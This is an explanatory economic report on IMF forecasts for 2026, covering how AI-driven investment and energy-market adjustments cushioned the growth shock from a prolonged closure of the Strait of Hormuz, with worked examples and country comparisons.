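In April, IMF staff described technology as one of several forces that were already helping growth. The others were easier trade policy, government spending in some countries and favorable financial conditions. Gourinchas wrote in the foreword to the IMF's (2026) April report that the war "will overwhelm these underlying forces". IMF staff used milder language in the executive summary, where they called the war "a significant counterforce".

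Staff were more hopeful still in the main text, where they wrote that the tailwinds might last long enough for the world economy to get through the disruption and then grow faster because of AI. They also listed a smaller-than-expected slowdown in AI-driven activity as an upside risk, but thought the dangers from the war were likely to outweigh it.

"Overwhelm" fits the adverse and severe scenarios better than the reference forecast, in which the war lowers growth by about 0.3 percentage points, to 3.1 percent. Gourinchas may have chosen the word with those scenarios in mind, since he also warned in the foreword about further attacks and a longer closure of the strait.

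IMF staff said the downgrade from January was small because of lower tariffs, existing government support, and carryover from strong growth around the turn of the year. They did not list new AI investment separately, but AI helped indirectly because technology exports were part of the strong growth at the end of 2025.

Carryover had a large effect on the forecast for advanced economies outside the Group of Seven and the euro area, such as Taiwan and South Korea. Staff raised these economies' 2026 growth forecast by 0.6 percentage points, to 2.6 percent, despite the war. But they cut the forecast for growth from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026, which excludes this carryover, by 1.3 points, to 1.5 percent.

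That left considerable room for growth to exceed the forecast if orders for chips and servers kept rising. Staff still estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in the near term, about as much as the war subtracted in the reference forecast. That gain would have offset only part of the loss in the adverse scenario.

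## May to September 2026: how AI spending reaches growth

In April, IMF staff described technology as one of several forces helping growth. In the July 8 update, they treated two forces as the most important, a negative supply shock from the war and a positive technology shock due largely to AI. They judged that demand for technology was offsetting part of the war's damage.

IMF staff changed their world growth forecasts only slightly, lowering 2026 from 3.1 to 3.0 percent and raising 2027 from 3.2 to 3.4 percent. Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy director of the IMF's research department, called this a "V-shaped recovery" at the press briefing, according to the IMF's *July 26 World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), a web page for broadcasters.

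### The July forecast

IMF staff used market commodity prices as of June 10 and assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would start to reopen in mid-July, with conditions roughly back to normal by March 2027. On these assumptions, oil would average $89 a barrel in 2026, $7 more than in April's reference forecast. A memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States and the announcement of a ceasefire on June 14 made a reopening look plausible. But *IMF lowers global growth estimate for this year* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that the United States bombed Iran again on July 7 and 8 and that President Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over. The reopening assumption was therefore already in doubt when the forecast came out.

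The revisions to world growth come more from the Gulf than from AI. IMF staff cut their 2026 forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 1.2 percentage points, to 0.7 percent, and raised the 2027 forecast by 1.9 points, to 6.5 percent, because they now expected a longer closure. The region produces roughly 8 percent of world output at PPP, so its revisions alone would lower world growth by about 0.1 points in 2026 and raise it by about 0.15 in 2027, close to the whole change in both years. The drop and rebound mostly reflect Gulf countries losing oil exports and later resuming them.

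AI's effect showed in the rest of the world, where the combined forecast hardly changed even though oil cost more than IMF staff had assumed in April. Upgrades for AI hardware makers and some energy exporters made up for downgrades elsewhere. Wiseman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *World economy expected to grow sluggish 3% this year, IMF says*, that the AI boom only partly offset the war's fallout.

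Brooks told reporters that the strength of AI investment "did surprise us relative to April", according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). This is better evidence for the offset than the headline forecast is, because AI could make up for new war damage only by exceeding what the country teams had expected. Even so, staff again assumed that the boom would slow from its current pace, and they listed exceptionally strong AI spending as a reason why growth might beat the forecast.

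### Around 3 percent, despite a wider war

The strait did not reopen on schedule. By September, Iran and the United States had both escalated their attacks and military activity had increased in Yemen, according to the Irish Examiner. IMF spokesperson Julie Kozack still told a briefing on September 10 that the world was on track for around 3 percent growth (Shalal and Campos, *IMF says global growth on track to reach 3% in 2026*, Reuters).

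Kozack was restating the July forecast in rounder terms. Georgieva had given a similar overview on August 25, also without new forecasts, according to Kitco's *IMF's Georgieva says global economy weathering energy shock, sees fiscal concerns* (2026). "Around 3 percent" could mean 2.9 or 3.1, which is too imprecise to show whether growth was running above or below the July forecast. But that forecast depended on a reopening that had not happened. If IMF officials still expected the same growth, something else must have gone better than staff had assumed. Kozack and Georgieva both cited AI and a series of adjustments in energy markets, but did not say how much each contributed.

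Kozack also described the mechanism more precisely than the July report had. According to IANS's *AI boom gives global growth lift* (2026), she described a "positive demand shock from the AI-led technology cycle" and said investment demand was lifting growth in the United States and some Asian countries. Such a shock can raise growth through construction, exports, orders to suppliers and the stock market, but the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

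### Building and equipping data centers

A company that builds a data center pays for the site, concrete, electricians, cooling, a power grid connection and servers. National statisticians count nearly all of this as investment, which is part of gross domestic product (GDP). Electricians and builders then spend some of their wages, which supports nearby shops and other businesses.

US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026). Business investment was again a strong source of growth in the first quarter of 2026. In August, Georgieva said that AI "started out as a US phenomenon" but was becoming a growth engine for the world as other countries built data centers, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Global Economy Caught Between Oil Shock And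 AI Investment Boom*.

How much AI investment adds to a country's GDP depends on how much of it is spent on imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but investment includes equipment made abroad, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. The import share is the part of investment spent on foreign goods, which does not add to the buyer's own GDP.

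Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center, 60 percent of it on imports. The 60 percent is an assumption, because the IMF says only that the import share of American technology spending is high. The company pays $40 to local builders, electricians and engineers and $60 to a foreign server maker. The server maker buys $20 of chips from another country and does the rest of the work in its own.

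| Economy | Investment | Exports | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the data center | +$100 | 0 | $60 | +$40 |
| Server maker's country | 0 | +$60 | $20 | +$40 |
| Chipmaker's country | 0 | +$20 | 0 | +$20 |
| World | +$100 | +$80 | $80 | +$100 |

The buyer's country spends $100, and its GDP rises by $40. World GDP rises by the full $100, because one country's imports are another's exports. A higher import share would move more of the gain abroad without changing the total. At 80 percent, GDP would rise by $20 in the buyer's country and by a combined $80 in the other two.

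The same dollar gain also adds more to growth in a small economy than in a large one. If the spending is $100 billion, the buyer's country and the server maker's country each gain $40 billion. This adds 0.13 percent to output in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, and 4 percent in a $1 trillion economy. A boom that American companies pay for can therefore raise growth far more in a small supplier country than in the United States, where the effect may be hard to see.

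The IMF's headline figure increases the suppliers' share of growth further, because PPP weighting gives more weight to countries with lower prices. By this measure, AI adds more to world growth with an import share of 60 percent than it would if American firms built all the equipment at home.

The example is simpler than reality. Part of the price of an imported server can flow back to an American company that designed its chips, so the true loss to imports may be smaller than customs data suggest. Data centers can also take electricians and loans away from other projects. According to the IMF article, AI-intensive sectors were growing quickly while construction as a whole, manufacturing and interest-sensitive industries lagged. If a builder would otherwise have built $15 of housing, the buyer's net gain is $25 instead of $40.

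The United States came close to this example at the end of 2025. The IMF's April report explained that technology spending was strong in the fourth quarter, but its high import share offset its effect on GDP. Taken literally, that means nearly all of the additional spending went abroad. This is possible over three months if companies install many more servers while construction continues at the same pace.

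The import share must have been lower over the whole year, since Jackson estimated that AI-related investment added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025. He does not make clear whether he had already subtracted imports. If he had not, an import share of 60 percent would reduce the contribution to 0.2 points.

The pattern continued in the first quarter of 2026. American companies invested heavily, but imports surged and consumer spending softened. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, less than the 2.5 percent IMF staff had forecast. In July, IMF staff left their 2026 growth forecast for the United States, where the AI boom began, at 2.3 percent, even though AI investment had surprised them.

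### Exports and profits of hardware makers

The upgrades went mainly to countries that sell the equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, annualized growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) exceeded the IMF's April forecast by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Growth in the remaining countries fell short by 0.3 points. The world economy grew by 3.0 percent instead of the expected 2.7.

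These figures do not quite show that four exporters lifted world growth above the forecast in the first quarter. The four produce only about 4 percent of world output at PPP, so a surprise of 4.4 points would raise world growth by a little under 0.2 points. If the other 96 percent of the world economy had fallen short by 0.3 points, world growth would have come in slightly below the forecast, not above it. The shortfall is therefore probably a simple average that gives a small island the same weight as China.

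China's economy grew at an annual rate of 8.1 percent that quarter, faster than staff had expected, and probably accounts for much of the remaining surprise. High-tech manufacturing and exports contributed, but so did public infrastructure spending that the government had brought forward. AI hardware exports from the four economies may explain somewhat more than half of the world's positive surprise, and China's technology industry may explain some of the rest.

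Trade forecasts are consistent with this. In July, IMF staff raised their forecast for world trade growth in 2026 from 2.8 to 3.5 percent but lowered their forecast for output. They attributed the pattern of trade partly to strong technology shipments, though companies were also rerouting goods and changing suppliers because of tariffs.

Real GDP, the measure behind the growth forecasts, counts quantities, so higher chip prices do not raise it the way selling more chips does. If a chipmaker ships the same number of memory chips at twice the price, its country's real GDP stays the same, but the country's income rises. The company can pay larger bonuses and dividends and the government collects more tax, so workers, shareholders and the government can all spend more. A country that pays $10 billion more for imported oil but earns $15 billion more from chips does not need to cut other spending.

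This helps explain how the IMF could raise its 2026 forecast for South Korea by 0.7 points even though the country depends heavily on energy from the Middle East. But chip buyers, including people buying phones, pay for the gain from higher prices. Higher chip prices therefore move income between countries without increasing the world's total income.

In October, Georgieva put the boom's effect at 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones, according to 金融界's *AI基建撑起全球3%增速？* (2026).

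### Orders further along the supply chain

The server maker in the example paid $20 of its revenue to a chipmaker, but real supply chains are longer. The chipmaker needs silicon wafers, gases and highly specialized machines, and the makers of those machines need lenses, motors and electronics. Data centers also need non-computing equipment, such as transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. BOFIT mentions both transformers and chips as products in strong demand. Countries that build few data centers and assemble no servers can still get orders. In August, Georgieva described other countries as "plugging into the supply chain", as quoted in Financial News' *"AI Investment Drives the Global Economy," Says IMF* (2026).

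IMF staff had a better measure of this trade in July than in April, when their figures for technology exports included phones and household electronics. The July definition of AI hardware covers processors, memory chips, data storage, computer parts and the machines that make semiconductors. It leaves out transformers and other power equipment, so it probably misses some countries that benefit from the boom. It also includes chips that end up in ordinary laptops and cars.

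Export figures for such goods still overstate the effect on output. In the example, customs officers record $80 of exports because they count the chips twice, once when they are shipped to the server maker and again as part of the finished server. The two exporting countries together produce only $60 of value. Semiconductors cross many borders before they reach a data center, and each crossing widens this gap.

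If suppliers expect the orders to last, they also build factories, which increases domestic investment as well as exports. At the July briefing, IMF officials attributed South Korea's upgrade to both investment and exports, according to the IMF transcript. The July report also mentions technology-related investment in Thailand.

This kind of investment reacts strongly to changes in demand. Suppose a chip plant runs at full capacity with 100 machines and replaces 10 of them a year. If chip orders rise by 10 percent, the plant needs another 10 machines, so its purchases double to 20. If chip orders then stay level, it needs only 11 replacements the next year. Machine sales drop by almost half even though chip sales have not fallen. Suppliers near the start of the chain therefore gain most when AI spending accelerates, and they lose orders as soon as that spending levels off.

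### Share prices, household spending and credit

Besides equipment orders, AI also supports growth through financial markets. When technology shares rise, the people who own them feel richer and may spend more. Companies with valuable shares can raise money easily. If investors are generally confident, firms in other industries can also borrow on better terms.

Financial conditions tightened sharply in early April and then eased. According to the July report, more than 80 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reported first-quarter profits above analysts' expectations. The stock markets of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which include many AI companies, did better than others in the following months. The average ratio of American share prices to profits stayed about the same, at a historically high level. The rise in share prices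 therefore seems to be explained more by higher profits than by new enthusiasm.

But some of these profits come from the AI boom itself. A company that buys servers for $100 usually spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, while the seller records the whole $100 as revenue at once. Profits across the economy therefore rise while investment is growing, before anyone knows whether the servers will earn back their cost.

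Higher share prices could raise household spending substantially. At January's valuations, a 10 percent rise in US share prices creates wealth equal to about 23 percent of annual US output. If shareholders spend an extra 2 cents a year for each dollar gained, an assumption made here for illustration, consumption rises by about 0.45 percent of output. The effect on US growth would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and Americans spend some of the money on imports.

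IMF officials believe that AI is supporting American consumer spending, but their evidence for this is weaker than for exports. Kitco reported that Georgieva said in August that AI investment was keeping American corporate earnings and consumer spending strong. As The Free Press Journal quotes her, however, she said that the United States was enjoying an AI boom and that its earnings and consumer demand "remain strong", without saying that the boom was the cause. In July, IMF staff wrote that AI-driven activity sustains consumption in the short term, but also reported that American consumer spending had softened in the first quarter.

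Easier finance may have mattered more, because tighter credit was one reason growth fell so far in April's adverse scenario. In June, Georgieva said that shares and other risky investments had rallied on strong earnings and that there was little sign of investors fleeing to safety. AI profits probably helped prevent the financial part of the scenario. Hopes for an end to the war also helped, and market prices are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

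A company pays the interest rate on government debt plus a margin for the risk that it will default. These margins were unusually small in July, but borrowing did not become cheaper for everyone because government borrowing costs had risen considerably since the start of the war. If the government's rate rises by 0.5 percentage points and a company's margin falls by 0.2, the company pays 0.3 percentage points more than before.

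### The size of AI investment in 2026

In its annual report, published on September 23, the IMF cited an estimate that AI investment led by the private sector could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026. 21世纪经济报道's *IMF称AI投资今年或超2万亿美元* (2026), an item in a Chinese business newspaper, makes clear that the figure comes from outside the IMF. However, 央广网's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元 成为增长重要驱动力* (2026) attributes it to the IMF itself.

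An investment of $2 trillion would equal a little under 2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, but only the increase over 2025 would count toward world growth. If companies had spent $1.5 trillion in 2025, a figure chosen for illustration, the increase would be $500 billion, or around 0.4 percent of world output. Some of that increase would reflect higher chip prices, so the contribution to real growth would be smaller.

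The $2 trillion probably also covers more than data centers. The IMF's article on AI and growth cites an estimate that data centers worldwide may require $6.7 trillion of capital spending by 2030, or about $1.1 trillion a year over the six years from 2025 to 2030. Either the $2 trillion also includes spending on things such as software or devices with AI features, or companies are spending much faster than the older estimate implied. Until the definition is clear, the figure is more useful for showing the scale of the boom than for calculating its effect on growth.

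The IMF warned in its annual report that companies increasingly rely on debt to pay for the most expensive projects, according to 金融界's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元 债务融资依赖同步扩大* (2026). The boom therefore depends on easy credit, which it also helps to create.

### No productivity gains from AI in the forecast

IMF staff assumed "no exogenous boost to productivity growth", meaning that they added no extra efficiency gain from AI to their forecast. A reader of the July report could still think that AI was already making the world economy more productive, because economists usually use the report's term "technology shock" for a gain in efficiency. Georgieva and Kozack later used the term "demand shock", which more accurately describes what the staff included.

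IMF staff assumed in their US forecast that productivity, which had been growing unusually fast before AI came into wide use, would keep growing strongly. They did not include a further gain from ordinary businesses such as banks, hospitals and factories adopting AI.

They had little evidence for such a gain. In June, Georgieva wrote that most countries had yet to feel the effect of technology on productivity and growth. In September, Kozack treated that effect as a medium-term question, and the IMF did not yet have an updated estimate. The annual report is a little more positive. According to 金融界, it describes the recent speed-up in US productivity as partly an early benefit of AI. This goes further than Jackson, who found in April that AI adoption explained little of the speed-up. The two may differ only in emphasis, since "partly" can mean a small part.

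This matters because weak productivity growth has held back the world economy for years. The World Bank (2026) attributed more than 40 percent of the slowdown in potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, to slower growth in total factor productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labor and capital.

Without productivity gains, AI investment offsets the energy shock in the IMF's forecast only through spending. Companies bought more equipment, which kept factories and builders busy while expensive energy reduced activity elsewhere. The equipment did not reduce the oil or labor needed to produce the same goods. The spending stops adding to growth once investment stops rising, whereas a gain in efficiency would last.

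AI spending also does not relieve inflation. In the earlier example with invented numbers, expensive energy raised prices by 0.6 percent, and the chip orders that restored output added another 0.2, for a total of 0.8 percent. If a productivity gain had restored output instead and lowered prices by 0.3 percent, the total increase would have been only 0.3 percent. In July, IMF staff advised that central banks may need to do more to prevent overheating where technology demand adds to inflation.

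Productivity gains from AI could also reach countries that make no hardware. A clinic in Kenya or an insurer in Portugal could become more efficient by using AI well, but neither gains from a server order placed in Texas unless its country supplies some of the parts. For now, AI spending in the forecast mainly supports growth in countries that build data centers or equip them. The companies buying that equipment are counting on productivity gains that IMF staff have not yet been willing to forecast.

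## October 2026: why the energy shock did less damage than feared

By October, IMF staff no longer expected a short war. They assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen in March 2027, about eight months later than they had assumed in July, and that conditions would broadly return to prewar levels by October 2027. The IMF's October report puts the average price of oil at $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The 2026 average is about 41 percent higher than the 2025 average, according to Xinhua.

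That average understates wartime prices because it includes January and February. If oil cost about $65 a barrel in those two months, it has to average about $102 over the other ten to reach $95.74 for the year.

IMF staff forecast world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027, up 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points from April. They had left the 2026 forecast unchanged since July but raised the 2027 forecast by 0.2 points, 后 reports. The longer closure therefore mainly made them expect inflation to last longer. They forecast core inflation of 3.9 percent in 2026 and 3.7 percent in 2027, according to ThaiPublica.

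### Oil close to the adverse scenario, growth far above it

In the adverse scenario that IMF staff modeled in April, expensive energy, rising inflation expectations and tighter credit reduced world growth to 2.5 percent in 2026. The October forecast was 3.1 percent, although oil was only about $4 cheaper than in that scenario. Lawder noted that the October figure was about even with the most optimistic of the April forecasts.

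| | April reference forecast | April adverse scenario | October baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, 2026 | $82 | about $100 | $95.74 |
| Oil price, 2027 | $76 | $75 | $87.39 |
| World growth, 2026 (percent) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| World growth, 2027 (percent) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| World inflation, 2026 (percent) | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| World inflation, 2027 (percent) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The contrast is even stronger in 2027, when oil costs $12 more than in the adverse scenario but growth is 0.4 points higher. Some of that growth, however, comes from Gulf producers resuming exports, so the 2027 comparison is weaker evidence that the world can cope with expensive oil. Inflation that year is slightly higher than in the adverse scenario.

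### The IMF's estimate: a loss of 0.3 points instead of 0.9

IMF staff attribute the small loss of growth mainly to adjustments in energy markets. They estimate that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nothing had made up for the lost supply. But Gulf producers rerouted some of their exports, producers elsewhere raised output, and governments and companies used their stocks. The world economy also needs less oil per unit of output than it used to. These energy-market adjustments reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

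At the Bangkok briefing, Tenreyro expressed the same estimate as a growth rate. Without the adjustments, she said, the world economy would have grown by 2.5 percent in 2026 instead of 3.1 percent.

The calculation behind the 2.5 percent figure removes the energy-market adjustments (the rerouted exports, the extra output, the use of stocks and the savings) but keeps the AI boom. The 0.6-point difference therefore measures the effect of those adjustments, which would have cushioned the shock even without the AI boom. Readers could easily mistake it for the effect of AI, because headlines credited AI with offsetting the energy shock.

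The figure also happens to match growth in April's adverse scenario, but it doesn't confirm that scenario, because the two calculations have little in common. The April loss included the effects of inflation expectations and financial conditions as well as energy prices. In October, staff estimated how much worse the loss of Gulf energy would have been without the adjustments.

Xinhua gives the two totals, 0.9 and 0.3, but not how they were calculated or how much each adjustment contributed. The IMF's earlier figures allow a rough check.

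The smaller number, 0.3 points, looks low but possible. Oil in the October baseline costs 54 percent more in 2026 than IMF staff had assumed in January. By Georgieva's rule of thumb from March, that would reduce world output by 0.5 to 1.1 percent. But the rule includes some of the harm from rising inflation expectations and tighter credit. In the model behind the adverse scenario, energy prices alone took a little over 0.4 points off growth, which is much closer to 0.3.

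Lost output in the Gulf could account for most of that 0.3. Judging by the IMF's cuts to its regional forecasts in April and July, the wider region lost perhaps 3 to 4 points of growth, which alone would lower world growth by about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Very little of the 0.3 would then reflect damage in Asia, Europe and Africa, so either it is a low estimate or gains for energy exporters outside the Gulf cancelled much of the loss for importers.

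The larger number, 0.9 points, is harder to check because nobody has observed a year in which the strait was closed and markets failed to adjust. Even in April's severe scenario, with oil at about $110 in 2026 and gas at three times the price in the January forecast, energy prices took only 0.6 points off growth. If damage rises in proportion to the price, a loss of 0.9 points would require oil at about $135 for the year and even more expensive gas. Shortages could cause the same loss at a lower price. A loss of 0.9 points is therefore plausible for a closure this long, but it depends heavily on how expensive oil would have become.

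### Rerouted exports and extra output elsewhere

The Saudi and Emirati pipelines that bypass the strait had room for about 18 to 28 percent of its normal flow. The two countries' customers still get some of their oil, though often later and at a higher shipping cost.

The April figures suggest that rerouting and other replacement supplies at first made up for roughly a third of the oil the strait used to carry. The strait normally carried about 20 percent of the world's oil, but Georgieva put the loss at about 13 percent, a difference of about 7 million barrels a day. Pipelines probably account for most of the difference, since new wells take longer than a few weeks to drill.

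The pipelines help some Gulf countries much more than others. IMF staff expect Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, and they expect double-digit declines in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar. Saudi Arabia differs from these countries in other ways too, so its pipeline alone does not account for the gap. IMF staff also cut their Saudi forecast by 5 percentage points between July and October, which shows that a pipeline offers only limited protection in a long war.

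Rerouting can continue for as long as the pipelines and ports work, but exporters can't expand it quickly once the pipelines are full. The war could also disrupt it, because tankers sailing from the Red Sea directly to Asia pass Yemen, where military activity had increased by September.

In August, Georgieva cited increased supply from outside the Gulf as one reason the world economy was coping (The National, 2026). Expensive oil encourages producers elsewhere to drill more wells, delay maintenance and keep old fields open. This adds little at first, because much of oil companies' spare capacity is in the Gulf, but it can add much more over a year or two. Extra output is therefore one of the few adjustments that should grow the longer the closure lasts.

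Gas producers had less room to respond, since American export plants were already nearly full.

### Why stocks can cover only part of the loss

Governments hold emergency oil stocks for crises like this one, and oil companies and refiners hold commercial stocks to keep operating. Drawing on either lets consumers use more oil than producers supply, so prices rise less and fewer factories have to stop.

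But the stocks are small compared with the loss. At the loss the IEA projected for April, 14.7 million barrels a day, the agreed emergency release of 400 million barrels would last 27 days. If the loss had then averaged 10 million barrels a day until March 2027, it would have added up to about 3.7 billion barrels over the year, more than nine times the agreed release. Stocks could only help fill the gap while other supplies grew and users cut back.

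In July, IMF staff already called the relief from commercial and strategic stocks temporary. They wrote that the ceasefires and the memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States had helped bring prices down from their April peaks, partly by giving companies a reason to run down inventories during what looked like a brief shortage. A refiner that expects oil to become cheaper next month would rather use what it has than buy more today.

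Many of these companies probably used their stocks sooner than they would have if they had known how long the strait would stay closed. This kept prices lower in the summer but left less oil for the winter.

By October, the IMF was warning that inventories were falling toward stress levels at which prices could jump. Egypt Independent reported the warning under the headline *Declining oil reserves and rising debt threaten global economy* (2026). The Guardian's article, published in Russian by InoSMI as *Запас прочности на пределе. Вот что ждет мировую экономику* (2026), described state oil reserves as running out.

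Low oil stocks can cause problems well before storage tanks are empty. Pipelines need oil in them to work, refineries need a steady supply of the right grades, and oil stored in one country may not help a refinery in another. Once stocks approach the minimum that companies need for daily operations, even a small interruption can make buyers scramble for the remaining cargoes.

Releasing oil from stocks differs from raising output because stocks run out. If governments and companies release 2 million barrels a day for six months, the market loses that supply when they stop. If they then buy 1 million barrels a day to refill their stocks, the supply available to everyone else will be 3 million barrels a day lower than during the release.

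In August, Georgieva cited this need to refill strategic oil and gas reserves when she warned that the energy shock was not over. She also cited the coming northern winter and rising energy demand from AI investment, according to Gulf Industry. Data centers need power, so the AI boom also makes it somewhat harder for energy markets to adjust.

Running down stocks may also have made the high price less harmful. IMF staff found that price increases caused by a physical loss of supply do greater and longer-lasting economic damage than those caused by geopolitical risk. While stocks last, factories can still get fuel and some of the high price reflects fear of a future shortage, but once stocks run out, the same price is more likely to come with missed deliveries.

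### Substitution, efficiency and lower oil intensity

Some users switched to other sources of energy. Tenreyro included renewables among the substitutes, and Georgieva spoke of "some reversal back to coal". Substitution works best in electricity generation, where a power company with an idle coal plant can replace gas within days, although this causes more pollution. It helps less in transport, the main use of oil, because trucks, for example, need diesel.

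Other users consumed less. In September, Kozack described efforts to curb demand as one of the ways the world had coped, according to the Irish Examiner. But lower demand for oil protects growth only if output does not fall with it. An airline can save fuel by carrying the same number of passengers on fewer, fuller flights, or by cancelling flights so that passengers stay at home, which reduces output. Oil consumption falls in both cases, so consumption figures alone can't distinguish between them.

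Tenreyro warned that efficiency gains and oil stocks were both close to their limits. For efficiency, this is probably because the easiest savings come first. Drivers can slow down and offices can turn down the heating immediately, but replacing trucks, boilers and industrial furnaces takes years. Once the easy savings are used up, users who can't afford the fuel have to cut their activity.

The world economy also used less oil per unit of output when the war began than it had in the 1970s. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Gourinchas made this point in April and credited renewables, nuclear power and greater efficiency. Lower oil use makes a price rise less costly. If an economy uses 0.6 barrels of oil for every $1,000 of output, a $30 rise in the price of a barrel adds $18 in costs, or 1.8 percent of output. At 0.3 barrels, the extra cost is 0.9 percent of output.

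Unlike a stock of oil, lower oil intensity can't run out, since a country that has already replaced its oil-fired power stations does not have to do it again. Most of the decline happened over previous decades and so was not a response to the war. The press accounts don't make clear which part of the decline the IMF counted. Xinhua includes the world economy's lower oil intensity in the estimate, while ThaiPublica mentions improvements in efficiency. If staff included the long-term decline, the 2.5 percent growth figure describes a world that did not adjust in 2026 and also had an oil intensity closer to past levels. The adjustments made during the war would then account for less than 0.6 points.

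Research from outside the IMF supports the general argument, though not the exact size of the effect. *Chokepoint disruptions and their macroeconomic consequences* (Zampolli, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that substitution and drawing on inventories have helped limit the loss of output from such disruptions, though often with higher input prices. This fits the October forecast, in which growth holds up much better than price stability. A factory that replaces Gulf oil with a more expensive shipment from elsewhere keeps producing but has higher costs to pass on to its customers.

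### Why the same oil price did less harm than in April's model

Rerouting, extra output and oil stocks help explain why a year-long closure did not make oil far more expensive. But they work largely by keeping the price down, so they don't fully explain why oil at about $96 did so much less damage than oil at about $100 did in the adverse scenario. Much of the remaining difference must come from the scenario's other conditions.

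These were rising inflation expectations, tighter credit and central banks focused on inflation. IMF slides published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, show a limited impact on commodity prices, inflation expectations and financial conditions only in the reference forecast.

In 2026, oil cost nearly as much as in the adverse scenario, but expectations and financial conditions were closer to the reference forecast. In July, IMF staff described movements in all three channels as relatively limited, though they cautioned that the effects were still at an early stage and that surveys of manufacturers pointed to weaker growth ahead.

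The October inflation forecast suggests that a wage-price spiral had not developed. It puts world inflation in 2026 at 4.7 percent, which is 0.3 points higher than in the reference forecast and 0.7 points lower than in the adverse scenario. Some of the gap with the adverse scenario could be because gas was cheaper than that scenario assumed. Forecast inflation for 2027 is higher than in the adverse scenario, probably because energy stays expensive for longer, so inflation expectations could still rise later.

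Financial conditions only partly followed the adverse scenario. Government borrowing costs stayed high, but the broader tightening of early April did not last. In October, IMF staff still described US financial conditions as easy and wrote that investors took a benign view of the conflict, helped by the technology boom.

Governments also helped. IMF staff credited fiscal measures with easing energy costs for households and companies, and defense spending was rising too. The energy measures shift some of the cost from today's consumers to public debt. They support spending in 2026 but don't produce more oil, so they are separate from the energy-market adjustments.

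Based on a rough estimate from the April model, growth in the adverse scenario would have been about 2.9 percent if energy had been expensive but expectations and credit had stayed stable. Starting from the preconflict forecast instead of January's gives about 3.0 percent.

That leaves only about 0.1 points of the gap to October's 3.1 percent for everything else, including slightly cheaper oil, government support and AI spending beyond what staff had assumed in April. This figure is only a rough indication, because rounding alone could double or eliminate it, and some negative surprises may have partly offset larger positive ones. Financing tightened for some borrowers, so calm markets probably contributed somewhat less than calculated here, and the other factors somewhat more.

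AI may also account for part of the calm, through the effect of technology profits on share prices and credit. The rest depended on people still believing that inflation would come down and investors still believing that the war would end, neither of which required AI investment.

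## October 2026: which economies gained and which were left out

In its October forecast, the IMF expects world growth to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026. Growth in advanced economies edges up from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, while growth in emerging market and developing economies drops from 4.5 to 3.7 percent. The IMF counts Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other wealthy oil producers among the emerging economies, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries.

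Most countries' prospects depend largely on how exposed they are to expensive energy and how much they sell to the AI industry or spend on AI themselves. MarketWatch's *The global economy is starting to look K-shaped* (2026) puts countries with little exposure to the war and a large part in the technology upturn on the rising arm of the K, and energy importers with few links to technology on the falling arm. According to ThaiPublica, Tenreyro said at the Bangkok briefing that borrowing costs are another reason countries' prospects differ.

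The table's figures for South Korea and Taiwan come from *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향…"세계경제 하방 리스크, 기술주 변동성 변수* (김, 2026), an article on the Korean news site inews24 that compares the two countries' forecasts. The other figures come from MarketWatch. All growth rates are in percent.

| Economy | Energy | Link to the AI boom | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Net exporter | Largest builder of data centers | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
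| South Korea | Importer | Memory chips | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Taiwan | Importer | Processors and servers | 8.8 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| China | Importer, but mostly self-sufficient | Buyer and supplier | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Euro area | Importer | Small | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Japan | Importer | Chipmaking machines and materials | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Britain | Importer | Small | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| India | Importer | Small | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

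### The United States

The United States is in a good position because it builds data centers and exports more energy than it imports. Expensive oil still hurts American drivers, but much of the extra money they pay goes to American producers, so the country as a whole loses little.

Even so, IMF staff have kept their 2026 growth forecast for the United States at 2.3 percent since April. Lawder reported that AI investment had led to upgrades for advanced economies that build AI platforms, but the US upgrade is only for 2027, by 0.2 percentage points from April. Faster AI spending can raise forecasts in Asia first, because so much of the hardware is imported.

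IMF staff give several reasons for U.S. growth of 2.3 percent: consumer spending, government support for demand, easy financial conditions and good productivity growth. They also include technology investment, but only what is left after subtracting its large import content. AI is therefore one of several supports for American growth, and the IMF does not rank them.

Canada is also a large net exporter of energy, but the IMF expects its growth to slow from 1.9 to 1.1 percent. Canada builds far fewer data centers than the United States, and trade tensions between the two countries have probably hurt Canada more than oil revenue has helped it.

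### South Korea's energy bill and its chips

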